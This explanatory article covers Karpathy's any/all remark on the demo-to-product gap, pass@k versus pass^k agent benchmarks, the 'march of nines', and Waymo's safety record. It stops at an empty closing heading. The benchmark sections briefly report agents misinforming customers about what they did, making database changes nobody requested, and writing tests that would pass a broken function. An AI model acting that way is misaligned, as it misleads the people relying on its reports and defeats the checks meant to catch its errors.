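# Karpathy's "demo is works.any(), product is works.all()" and the reliability of AI systems

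## What Karpathy said and where the line comes from

"Demo is works.any(), product is works.all()" is a remark by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about the demo-to-product gap, the difference between a system that works in a demonstration and one that people can depend on. It borrows two functions from the programming language Python to say that a system has to work only once for a demo but every time for a product. Karpathy used the line in a June 2025 keynote to students and young founders. He was arguing against the slogan that 2025 would be the year of AI agents, systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction.

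According to Kahn (2026), in *The Karpathy Loop*, Karpathy was one of OpenAI's founding employees. He was director of AI at Tesla from 2017 to 2022 and, according to his website biography, led the computer vision team for Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

### How any() and all() work

Both functions take a collection of true-or-false values and return a single one. Suppose a self-driving car makes three trips and manages the first two without help, but not the third. In Python, that record is the list [True, True, False]. For this list, any() returns True because at least one item is true, while all() returns False because one item is not.

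In *Chapter 4* of a Python course at Imperial College London, Josiah Wang introduces any() as shorthand for a loop that goes through a list of numbers and stops as soon as it finds an even one. all() also stops early, at the first False. If the list is a car's trips on public roads, any() returns True after one good trip, whatever happens on later trips. all() returns False after one bad trip and can return True only after checking every trip, which it can never do because the list has no end.

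The dot in Karpathy's version comes from NumPy, a Python library for arrays, which are ordered collections of values. In plain Python, the expression would be `any(works)`. NumPy also allows `arr.any()` and `arr.all()`, as Josiah Wang shows in *Chapter 6* of the same course. So `works` is the name of an array with one entry for each situation the system might encounter.

No product meets the standard of works.all() if it is taken literally. In the keynote itself, Karpathy mentioned that several leading language models had gone down in the preceding days and left people unable to work, yet those models were still products. The line is a slogan that leaves out degrees of reliability. He added them four months later with the "march of nines", his claim about how much work each further step in reliability takes.

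### Earlier versions and the keynote

Karpathy had been circling the point for some years. In January 2022 he posted a joke he had overheard in a chat, "Everybody gangsta until real-world deployment in production", and Karpathy, in *fave tweets wall*, lists it among his favourites. ("Production" is programmers' word for live use by real customers.)

A fuller version appears at the start of Eugene Yan's (2023) *Patterns for Building LLM-based Systems & Products*, a long guide for engineers working with large language models (LLMs), the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In the passage Yan quotes, Karpathy describes a large class of problems that are easy to imagine and to build demos for, but "extremely hard to make products out of". His example is self-driving cars. Showing a car drive itself around a block is easy, but turning that into a product takes a decade. Karpathy doesn't say in this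 passage why the product takes so long. The Python version explains it by giving the demo and the product different tests, so that passing the first leaves most of the second unchecked.

Yan's guide also describes what engineers do about this. The first of its seven patterns is "evals", sets of test cases with expected outputs, which a team collects for its own task and reruns after every change to see whether anything broke. In the terms of Karpathy's later line, an eval set is a finite part of the `works` array that someone has written down. Yan compares working without one to flying blind. Similarly, Python's `all()` returns `True` for an empty list, so a system with no test cases would pass.

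Karpathy gave the keynote in San Francisco at AI Startup School, an event run by the startup investor Y Combinator. The official recording, Karpathy (2025), *Software Is Changing (Again)*, appeared on 19 June and lasts just under 40 minutes. Most of it is about his broader thesis that language models are a new kind of computer that people program in English.

The exact wording of the line comes from Shawn Wang's *Andrej Karpathy on Software 3.0* (2025), which the newsletter Latent Space published on 17 June, the day of the talk. Wang did not attend in person, but he collected slides and notes that attendees had posted and worked out their order. He put the line in quotation marks under the heading "The Demo-Product Gap", right after a story about a car ride. A transcript of the official video has the story in the same place but does not include the line.

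A second trace of it appears in a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News, reproduced by the site frontpage, about a separate transcript that an attendee published. One reader, making fun of how often Karpathy asked his audience to imagine things, copied out four examples. In the last, Karpathy asks people to think of `works` as a "binary array" of situations, recording what works and what doesn't. The other three match sentences in the official video almost word for word and come in the same order as in the talk, so very probably the fourth is genuine too and Karpathy was explaining the line to the audience as he showed it. It is unclear why the video transcript lacks the sentence. An editor may have cut it, or the transcription software, which garbled and repeated several other passages, may have skipped it.

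### The ride around Palo Alto

The story behind the line is about a demo that went perfectly. A friend who worked at Waymo, then still Google's self-driving project (Electrek, 2025), offered Karpathy a ride in a self-driving car around Palo Alto, California. They drove for about 30 minutes on highways and ordinary streets, and the human on board never had to take over. Karpathy photographed the ride with Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a built-in camera. He came away believing that self-driving was imminent.

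Karpathy told the audience that engineers were still working on the problem twelve years later. Waymo's cars looked driverless, but he said there was still a good deal of remote operation and human involvement behind them. By then he expected the technology to succeed, but it had taken far longer than the ride had led him to think.

In the keynote, Karpathy said the ride was in 2013. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in October 2025, he said it was in 2014 "or something like that", and Shawn Wang also wrote 2014 in his notes on the keynote. Both of Karpathy's dates are from memory, so any count of the years from that demo to a working service could be off by about a year.

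Karpathy's half-hour ride was a substantial test, because mixed driving contains many separate situations, such as junctions, merges, cyclists and parked vans. The car handled every one of them, so it passed all() as well as any() on the situations that came up that day. Karpathy's mistake was to treat them as representative of a much larger set, with other cities, other weather and the odd events that a driver meets once a year. Because the drive was faultless, it gave him no hint of what was missing, as even one awkward moment at a crossing would have.

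Language models add a further difficulty, which Karpathy described earlier in the keynote as "jagged intelligence". The models of the time could solve hard problems and then make mistakes that practically no person would make. His examples were the errors that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 and that "strawberry" contains two r's. Someone who sees a person solve a difficult mathematics problem can safely assume that the person can also compare two decimals, but could not assume this of these models. In a post that Shawn Wang reprints, Karpathy adds that it is "not always obvious which is which", though users develop some feel for it over time. The False entries in the array are therefore not concentrated among the difficult tasks, where a careful buyer would look for them.

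### MenuGen

Karpathy's second example in the keynote was MenuGen, a small web app he made because he often could not picture the dishes on a restaurant menu. The app generates an image of each dish from the user's photo of the menu. He built it by "vibe coding", his term for telling a language model in ordinary English what to make and accepting its code mostly unchanged. He had a demo running on his laptop within a few hours, but turning it into a real product took another week.

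Karpathy spent the week on logins, payments, a domain name and deployment, which means putting a program on a server where the public can reach it. Hardly any of this was programming. He worked in a web browser, clicking through the settings pages of one service after another. To let people sign in with a Google account, he had to follow a long list of instructions from Clerk, a company that provides login systems, on which addresses to open and which menu options to pick. He asked the audience why a computer was giving him these instructions when it could have carried them out itself.

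The delay came from parts of a product that the MenuGen demo lacked. Nothing in this account suggests that the model was unreliable; Karpathy did not report that it drew the wrong dish one time in ten, or that it failed on handwritten menus. The any/all line can still cover the case, but only if the entries in the array are requirements, such as pictures (True), login (False) and payments (False), instead of situations. That array is short, the developer knows its contents in advance, and a week of tedious work can turn every entry to True. The list of things that can happen to a car is long, its contents can't all be known in advance, and a week of work can't turn every entry to True.

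To reduce the kind of delay he had with MenuGen, Karpathy wanted companies to rebuild their services so that AI agents could set them up. Companies could publish documentation in simple text formats that language models read easily, and replace each instruction to "click" with a command that an agent can run. Vercel, the hosting company he had used, was already making that change. Better documentation would have saved him most of a week, but it wouldn't help a car handle an unfamiliar kind of roadworks. If an impressive AI demo hasn't become a product a year later, that alone doesn't prove that the model keeps failing, because the company may be stuck on billing.

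For some software, the gap between demo and product hardly exists. Karpathy also told the audience about a very basic iPhone app that he built and had running on his phone within a day, in a programming language he did not know. He was its only user. Such an app needs no login, and a crash inconveniences only its author.

### Partial autonomy

Karpathy therefore advised building fewer "flashy demos of autonomous agents" and more products with partial autonomy, in which the AI does part of the work, a person checks it, and the AI's share can be adjusted. He compared the options to the film hero Iron Man's armoured suit, which strengthens the man inside but can also fly off and act alone. He told the founders that because the models of 2025 were so fallible, they should build suits rather than robots.

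He called the adjustable part an "autonomy slider", and his main example was Cursor, a code editor with built-in language models. At the lowest setting, the model only completes the line the programmer is typing. Higher settings let it rewrite a selected passage, then a whole file, and finally anything in the project. The programmer picks a setting to suit the difficulty of the task. Karpathy gave Tesla's Autopilot as another example. The screen in the car shows the driver what the neural network has detected, and the system took over more and more of the driving during his five years at Tesla.

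If a user checks each edit and rejects the bad ones, an error only means another attempt, so a model that is right most of the time can be part of a product that is right nearly always. This holds only as long as the user catches the errors, which is why so much of Karpathy's advice was about making checking fast and easy. He said an agent could produce a thousand lines of new code instantly, but he was still the bottleneck because he had to make sure that the code did the right thing and introduced no bugs or security holes.

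Karpathy suggested that both the software and the user can help with this. Software can make the AI's work quicker to check by presenting it visually instead of as text to read. Cursor, for example, marks added code in green and deleted code in red, and the programmer accepts or rejects a change with a keystroke. The user can keep the AI "on the leash" by asking for small, concrete changes, because a vague request tends to produce work that fails the check and has to be redone. Karpathy was planning to apply the same principle to teaching. He did not believe that a student could simply ask a chatbot to teach physics, so he imagined one app in which a teacher creates a course with AI help and another that takes students through it. Someone can then inspect the finished course before any student sees it.

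The keynote gave no figures on how often people catch a model's mistakes, and its two main examples differ more in this respect than Karpathy suggested. A programmer can take ten minutes over a suspicious change, while a driver supervising Autopilot may have a second. The case for partial autonomy is therefore stronger in software, which is what most of his audience had come to build. Karpathy saw partial autonomy as temporary. He expected the slider to move from left to right over a "decade of agents", and he advised founders to include the slider in their products from the start so that they could hand over more of the work as the models improved.

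## Working once and working every time, in numbers

Researchers who test AI agents have a separate measure for each half of Karpathy's line. Both build on pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which corresponds to Python's any(). The second, pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed, which corresponds to all().

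pass@k is the older measure. Mark Chen and colleagues published the standard way of estimating it in 2021, in a paper on language models that write code. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers under a company's rules. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, sum up the difference in two questions: whether retries can rescue a task, and whether success is reproducible.

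### Repeating one task

Let p be the chance that an agent succeeds in one attempt at a given task. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

If p = 0.7, three attempts all fail with probability 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so pass@3 is 97.3%. All three succeed with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so pass^3 is 34.3%. Someone who records three attempts and shows the best one will nearly always have a good demo, but a customer who needs the task done three days in a row will usually see at least one failure.

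The same program can give different results on the same task. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks and found that results varied even at temperature zero, where in theory they should not. They point to rounding in the hardware and to the way servers process requests in batches. Two runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then arrived at different solutions. An agent's overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between its best and worst run.

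Outside a test, attempts may not be independent. During an outage at the model's provider, every attempt fails. A customer with an unusual account may hit the same fault on every visit, however often the agent succeeds for other people. Milletarì and Kundu's statistical model can represent the unusual account, because it gives each task its own success rate and some tasks can be much harder than others. But given those rates, it treats all attempts as independent, whether on the same task or on different ones, so it can't represent an outage.

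### Which cases fail

Karpathy's `works` array holds different situations, whereas the formulas above describe repeats of a single one. `all()` can apply to either, and an average success rate doesn't show whether a system fails in particular situations or intermittently on repeats of the same one.

One system might succeed 70% of the time on every task, while another always succeeds on 70% of the tasks and never on the rest. Both average 70%, but over 20 attempts per task, the even system has a pass^20 of 0.7^20, or about 0.08%, while the uneven one has a pass^20 of 70%. The even system does better on pass@20, reaching practically 100% while the uneven one stays at 70%. A company could use the uneven system once it knew which tasks that system fails, but it would have to check every result from the even one.

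In less extreme cases too, differences between tasks raise pass^k and lower pass@k for a given average success rate. Milletarì and Kundu give the example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80% of the time on the rest, for an average of 35%. Its pass^2 is 0.75 × 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.64, or 19%. An agent with a 35% chance on every task would have a pass^2 of 12%.

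An average can also hide the class of failures that matters most. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on analysing factory data in several stages. At certain points the agent had to check whether the data were fit for the next stage, for instance whether a measuring instrument was precise enough. The models rightly carried on in 92% of cases where the data were sound, but stopped or changed course in only 19% of cases where they were not. In 174 of the errors, the agent reported the correct diagnostic and then ran the analysis that the diagnostic ruled out. The mean of the two rates, about 56%, describes neither situation, and a demo on sound data would look excellent.

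### Thinkingbox

Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) compare the two measures most fully in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They built Thinkingbox, a test environment for office work, and ran 18 models 20 times on each of 507 tasks from five invented companies: a retailer, a hotel-booking firm, a car insurer, a bank and a consultancy. In one type of task, an employee asks to be enrolled in the onboarding courses she has not yet taken. The agent has to look up which courses those are, enrol her only in them and leave the request open until she finishes them. Another language model plays the employee or customer and reveals some facts only if the agent asks.

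After each run, a program compares the company's database with the one correct final state. The run fails if a change is missing, a value is wrong or an extra change was made, so each run is itself an all() test. Tasks take roughly four to nine actions on average, and a mistake in any of them can make the run fail. The database is reset before each new attempt, so it is reasonable to treat the runs as independent.

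Four of the strongest models show how differently systems can arrive at similar averages:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@20 | pass^20 | Tasks passed every time | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.50% | 79.09% | 47.53% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.36% | 91.12% | 30.62% | 128 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.31% | 71.01% | 46.89% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.37% | 93.89% | 17.60% | 68 | 31 |

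GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are about one point apart on pass@1. Astra succeeded all 20 times on 231 of the 507 tasks, failed all 20 times on 147, and succeeded about half the time on the remaining 129. If it had the same 58.31% chance on every task and its failures were independent, its pass^20 would be 0.5831^20, or about 0.002%, and it would most likely not have a perfect record on any task. Its failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, like those of the uneven system in the example above. Kimi-K3 is closer to the even system, with mixed results on 408 tasks.

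A successful demo is better evidence of reliability for Astra than for Kimi-K3, even though the two demos would look the same to a customer. Suppose a salesperson picks one of the tasks at random, runs it once and it works. For Astra, 78% of successful runs came from tasks that it passed every time, so the demo is a fair guide to what the customer will get on that task. For Kimi-K3, the figure is 23%.

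The pass^20 figures are slightly high because Li and colleagues raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power and average the results. A task with 19 successes and one failure therefore still counts for 0.95^20, or 36% of a full pass. If only tasks with 20 successes count, Kimi-K3 scores 13.4% and Astra scores 45.6%.

The tasks are also easier than real work in some ways. The simulated customers always cooperate and never change their minds, and on 477 of the 507 tasks an agent can pass even if it misinforms the customer about what it has done. Li and colleagues based the tasks on confidential records of real support cases but do not present them as a representative sample. The scores are more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often one would fail at a particular firm.

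### Code, faulty services and easy questions

Programming shows the same pattern. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 284 tasks, three times each. The agents had to answer questions about a large program, write tests for it or refactor it, which means reorganising the code without changing what it does. GPT-5.4, running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, had a pass@1 of 43.49% and a pass^3 of 29.2%. If every task had been equally likely to fail and the runs had been independent, its pass^3 would have been about 8%. The higher figure means that much of the failure is concentrated in particular tasks. Three runs are too few to show which tasks are safe, though, because an agent that succeeds at a task 80% of the time will pass all three runs about half the time.

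*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on the same tasks while making a growing share of their calls to simulated online services return an error or a delay. When 60% of calls went wrong, Claude Opus 4.6's pass^3 (success in all three attempts) fell from 70.8% to 56.5%, but its pass@3 (success in at least one of three) fell by only about four points. The largest drop in pass^3 among the three models tested was 24 points.

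The gap between working once and working every time can remain even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and they got at least one answer right in every family. Their average was 86% when the scoring required consistent success across repeated tries and variants.

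Most of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities, since four independent answers, each with a 96% to 98% chance of being right, would all be right only 85% to 92% of the time. Among the weaker models, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time was as large as 80 points. These simple questions are harder for models than they look, because Kelly and colleagues started only from questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. Everyday easy questions would produce fewer errors. Failures of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

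### When one success is enough

If someone can easily recognise a correct result, pass@k is the right measure. Mathematical proofs written in Lean are the clearest case, because a program checks every step. Once a proof has passed the checker, it doesn't matter how many earlier attempts failed or whether the model could do it again. Kelly and colleagues cite a Lean formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis as an example of how far models have come, even though they still get elementary questions wrong.

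Suppose a model proves a certain theorem in 5% of its attempts and the checker never makes a mistake. After 90 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.95^90, or 99%. In the other 1% of cases, the user knows that no proof was found. A model that fails 19 times out of 20 is therefore usable as a product, though it needs 20 attempts per theorem on average. Someone still has to check that the Lean statement is the one the mathematician meant, because the checker can't do that.

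Now suppose that the checker accepts every correct answer but also 10% of the wrong ones. In 1,000 attempts, the model produces 50 correct answers and 950 wrong ones, and the checker accepts all 50 correct answers and 95 of the wrong ones. Only 34% of the accepted answers are correct. More attempts don't raise that share, since they add right and wrong answers in the same proportion. If the model is right with probability p and the checker accepts a share f of wrong answers, the share of accepted answers that are correct is p / (p + (1 − p)f). For this model to reach 99%, the checker could accept only about one wrong answer in 1,900. For a model that is right 70% of the time, 96% of the answers accepted by the original checker would be correct.

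Checks in actual use can miss far more than 10% of failures. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed runs in Thinkingbox to see how many would have passed simpler checks. A check that only required the agent to end with a normal closing message would have accepted 85% of them. A stricter check, which also required that the agent had changed a record and that the last tool had reported no error, would still have accepted 67%. Ye and colleagues gave a language model the full transcript of each run and the grading code, and it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that their system caught with fixed rules.

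In software, the usual checker is a set of automated tests. For the refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas, tests alone would have given every model a pass rate of 60% to 80%. A checklist written by experts, which also covered things like whether the agent had removed the old code, gave rates 15 to 40 percentage points lower. Letting the agent write the tests doesn't solve this either. GPT-5.4 wrote tests for a function that processes email, and they would still have passed after Raghavendra and colleagues replaced the whole function with a single line that returns zero.

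Retrying also assumes that a failed attempt leaves nothing behind. In 43% of the failed Thinkingbox runs, the database contained a change that nobody had asked for. A test database can be reset, but a real company may already have sent the refund. A company could therefore get Kimi-K3's 93.89% only if it let the agent work on a copy of its records and could tell which attempt was right. The benchmark includes the correct final state for comparison, but a company that already had that wouldn't need the agent. Under the partial autonomy that Karpathy recommended, a person does the checking and has to catch errors before they take effect.

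A single success may be enough for misuse to cause harm. An attacker trying to break into a computer network can try again after every failure, and will usually know at once when an attempt has worked. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 300 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one. Safeguards therefore have to meet the all() standard, because the attacker needs only any(). A demonstration that would prove little about a product can still be evidence of risk.

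The strength of that evidence depends on what happens to the attacker after a failed attempt. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance that the defenders notice and shut the attacker out. The attacker then succeeds before being shut out only one time in six. A demonstration against an undefended target does not measure the chance of being shut out.

### How often is every time?

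No product meets all() literally, because in the formula for pass^k, p^k shrinks towards zero as k grows for any p below 1. A service that succeeds 99.9% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a failure, yet many people would still be glad to have it. The all() standard is useful only if it means a failure rate low enough for the use in question.

How low the failure rate must be depends mostly on the cost of a failure, so an agent reliable enough to be a product at one company could still be only a demo at another. If an agent saves a company $10 whenever it gets a task right, and a mistake costs $50 to fix, the agent pays for itself at any failure rate below about 17%. If a mistake costs $10,000, the failure rate has to be below 0.1%.

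The choice of k should also depend on how the system will be used. Three attempts are a reasonable test for something a customer does three times a year, but not for something a company does every minute. Scores with different values of k aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.4's 29.2% in SWE Atlas is for three attempts, while its 30.62% in Thinkingbox is for twenty.

Low failure rates also take many runs to verify. An agent that fails 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of succeeding 20 times in a row, so even a perfect record on one Thinkingbox task leaves considerable doubt about the agent's reliability on that task. To rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand with the same confidence, a team would need about 3,000 runs without a failure.

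## The march of nines and the record of self-driving cars

On Patel's podcast in October 2025, Karpathy called the process of getting from a working demo to a low failure rate a "march of nines". Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so a demo that works 90% of the time has only one nine, while 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Karpathy said that each further nine takes the same amount of work. He said that in his five years at Tesla, the team got through "maybe three nines or two nines" and that more remained.

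### The formula

Let c be the work that one nine takes and E the total work so far, both in a unit such as engineer-years. If Karpathy is right, then:

failure rate = 10^(−E/c)

The system fails 10% of the time after c units of work, 1% after 2c and 0.1% after 3c.

Each additional nine removes nine in ten of the remaining failures. In 10,000 trips, a car with one nine fails 1,000 times, a car with two nines fails 100 times and a car with three fails 10 times. This progress looks slow when measured by the success rate, because going from 90% to 99% adds nine percentage points, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9.

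Some retellings make the claim much steeper. Zabihi (2025), in *The March of Nines*, a post for the AI security company Superagent, writes that each nine takes as much work as all the previous ones combined. The same post quotes Karpathy contradicting this, since in his version each nine takes the same amount of work. If the first nine takes w units of work, five nines take 5w in Karpathy's version and 16w in the retelling (w + w + 2w + 4w + 8w). Nine nines take 9w and 256w, respectively.

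Taken literally, the formula implies that a product with five nines takes only five times the work of its demo. That is hard to reconcile with Karpathy's remark in the same interview that the demo is "very easy" and the product "very hard". In self-driving, though, even the demo took years. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, dates the start of Google's project to 2009. Karpathy's perfect ride around Palo Alto therefore came after four or five years of work. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, six or seven years after the ride.

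### From work to years

Karpathy gave no timetable for the remaining nines, and the following calculation is only an illustration, not his own. Two or three nines in five years is 20 to 30 months per nine. At that pace, four more would take about seven to ten years. A team that needed six months per nine would finish the same four in two years.

Both teams could be doing the same amount of work per nine. A company can shorten the time per nine without changing c by hiring more engineers, buying more computing power or using AI to do part of the engineering. The claim that each nine takes the same amount of work therefore doesn't imply any particular date.

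### A nine of what?

A failure rate needs a unit, such as a mile, a trip, a step or a whole task. Karpathy didn't say which unit he had in mind for Tesla, and the choice can change the count by several nines.

*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses Waymo's reports to a state regulator for July to September 2026. Waymo also publishes crash rates for five urban areas, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The table converts both sets of figures into nines.

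| What counts as a failure | Unit | Failure rate | Nines | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop for remote help | Ride | About 4 per 100 | 1.4 | Hubbard |
| Stop for remote help | Mile | 4.9 per 1,000 | 2.3 | Hubbard |
| Any collision, however minor | Ride | 49 per million | 4.3 | Hubbard |
| Any collision, however minor | Mile | 6.0 per million | 5.2 | Hubbard |
| Crash with any injury | Mile | 0.67 per million | 6.2 | Waymo |
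| Crash with serious injury or death | Mile | 0.01 per million | 8.0 | Waymo |

The same service has between one and eight nines. Even a high count may not be impressive, because human drivers on comparable streets have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which is 5.4 nines of injury-free miles. A robotaxi with five nines would be more dangerous than the average driver.

The unit also matters for any task with many steps. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each succeeds 99% of the time, and one failed step ruins the whole task. The chance of success is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. This is the same calculation as pass^k, with different steps in place of repeated attempts. For the task to succeed 90% of the time (one nine), each step has to succeed about 99.895% of the time (almost three nines).

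As long as failures are rare, a task with N steps fails about N times as often as a single step, so it has log10(N) fewer nines. To stay equally reliable on tasks ten times as long, a system needs one more nine per step. If each nine takes a constant amount of work c, as Karpathy says, this requires c more work, while staying equally reliable on tasks twice as long requires only about 0.3c.

These calculations assume that steps fail independently and that no error is ever repaired. If the system instead catches and repairs nine in ten of its errors before they do harm, a 1% error rate causes failures in only 0.1% of steps, and the 100-step task succeeds 90.5% of the time. Error recovery here adds a nine to the reliability of each step, raising it from 99% to 99.9%. A robotaxi that stops and asks for help is an example, since a delay is a much smaller failure than a crash.

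### Is the work per nine constant?

Karpathy's evidence was his experience at Tesla, and he offered no measurements. If the team achieved two nines instead of three, each nine took 50% more work on average. An average over five years can't show whether the last nine took as much work as the first.

A simple model shows when the claim would be true. Suppose a car has ten faults that each spoil one trip in 100, ten that each spoil one in 1,000, ten that each spoil one in 10,000, and so on. About 11% of trips fail at first. Fixing the ten most common faults reduces the failure rate to about 1.1%, and fixing the next ten reduces it to about 0.11%, so each nine takes ten fixes. But if rare faults outnumber common ones, as seems likely on public roads, each nine takes more fixes than the last.

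Rare faults are also harder to find. To observe 100 failures, a team needs about 1,000 trips when the car has one nine, 10,000 when it has two and 100,000 when it has three. If testing is a large part of the work, the work per nine can stay constant only if each test trip takes about a tenth of the work it took for the previous nine. Simulation can help, and so can a large fleet of customers' cars that send back data. Tesla had such a fleet, so Karpathy may have seen the work per nine grow more slowly than it would at a company that had to pay for every test mile.

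Waymo's figures show how reliability changed, but not how much work that took. From the second quarter of 2026 to the third, collisions in California fell from 291 to 201 while mileage rose 18%. By Hubbard's figures, the rate fell from about 10.3 to 6.0 per million miles, or roughly a quarter of a nine. At that pace, a full nine would take a little over a year. But the rate of stops for remote help did not improve, staying at 4.9 per 1,000 miles in both quarters.

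Over a longer period, the comparison with human drivers barely changed. Waymo reported an 82% reduction in injury crashes at 170 million miles. The figure was still 82% when Waymo (2026) reported on 220 million miles, and at 271 million. These figures are cumulative, so they change slowly, but the reduction over the last 100 million miles can't have been much larger than over the first 170 million, or the overall figure would have risen. The reduction in serious-injury crashes did rise, from 92% to 95%, but Waymo had only about three such crashes in total.

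Part of the explanation may be that Waymo's software can't prevent every crash. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, and 88 of its roughly 182 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, which include those where another driver hits a Waymo from behind. At intersections, where a careful driver has more influence, Waymo had 15 injury crashes, compared with 404 expected for human drivers. If other people cause a fixed share of the crashes, the failure rate levels off however much work the company does, and the formula no longer holds. Waymo was also expanding into new areas during this period, so its cars faced new situations as they improved.

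### Waymo in late 2026

When Patel said that self-driving had taken a decade, Karpathy objected that it was "nowhere near done". He traced the first demos to the 1980s, including a truck that drove itself at Carnegie Mellon University in 1986. He saw the end point as self-driving at such a scale that people no longer needed a driving licence. He argued that Waymo had very few cars, that the service was uneconomical and that remote workers were more involved than passengers might expect. He also said he loved Waymo and used it all the time.

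Waymo's fleet had since grown considerably, to about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026, and the company planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. The service covered 14 cities in early September (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*) and 15 metropolitan areas by 20 October (Herger, 2026, *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*). In November, Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week.

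Waymo's service is a product by any ordinary standard, but it is far from Karpathy's end point. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars covered about 50 million miles in four cities, while people drove about 222 billion miles in the same places. Waymo has since driven several times as far, but even with 20,000 cars, people would still do nearly all the driving.

Karpathy's doubt about the economics also remains. Waymo borrowed $5 billion in the autumn of 2026 and plans to spend some of it on the new cars. Its lenders evidently expect to be repaid, but the loan doesn't show that a ride covers its cost. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter had no passenger, up from 41.1% in the second. An empty car earns no fare but still wears out and sometimes needs remote help. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, or that Waymo may have been preparing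 new areas, in which case the share could fall again.

The safety record is the strongest evidence that Waymo has moved well beyond a demo, and it doesn't rest only on the company's own analysis. IIHS researchers examined crash reports from 2021 to 2024, keeping only crashes serious enough that a person would probably have called the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the overall rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a difference of half a nine. The advantage varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo had 4% more.

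Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, argues in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) that beating human drivers isn't enough and that robotaxis need to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. Each order of magnitude is one nine. Waymo is about 0.75 nines better than human drivers on injury crashes and 1.3 nines better on serious ones. Reimer also points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so old miles may be weak evidence of how safe the current cars are.

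### Freeways

Despite those averages, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, calling their operation there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Six days earlier, three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on a highway near Burlingame. In a separate incident in San Francisco, a Waymo had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets.

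It was the second such pause in 2026. After similar incidents in May, Waymo stopped freeway rides, made corrections and gradually brought the rides back from late July, but the corrections didn't stop the cars from entering construction zones. Freeway construction zones fit Karpathy's description on the podcast of the "different pockets of behavior that need patching" when a product comes into contact with reality.

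Waymo said the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions, so they would not show up in its injury rates. The human benchmarks behind its 82% figure don't cover freeways. A regulator may reasonably judge the service by these rare failures rather than its average record on ordinary streets.

### The people behind the cars

Karpathy said that the companies had moved the driver "to somewhere where you can't see them" rather than removing the driver, though he admitted that he didn't know the specifics of Waymo. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, when the fleet had 3,000 vehicles. That is about one person for every 43 cars, far too few to be driving them. Waymo says that the staff respond when a car requests information, and that its software can reject their advice.

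The California reports also show that Waymo's cars stopped for remote help 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles. At that rate, the four million miles Waymo drove each week in February would have led to about 19,600 stops a week, fewer than two an hour for each person on duty. Karpathy was right that people are still involved, but the cars do most of the driving without them.

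Some remote workers can move a car as well as advise it. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Waymo has remote centres in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and that only a US-based response team can move a stopped car. In a letter to Senator Markey, Tesla acknowledged that remote workers occasionally drive its cars, at up to 10 miles per hour, and described this as a last resort.

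Remote staff can also introduce errors. US Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff in 2026, and all seven claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice. His office says a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo casts doubt on that claim.

### Tesla's driverless service

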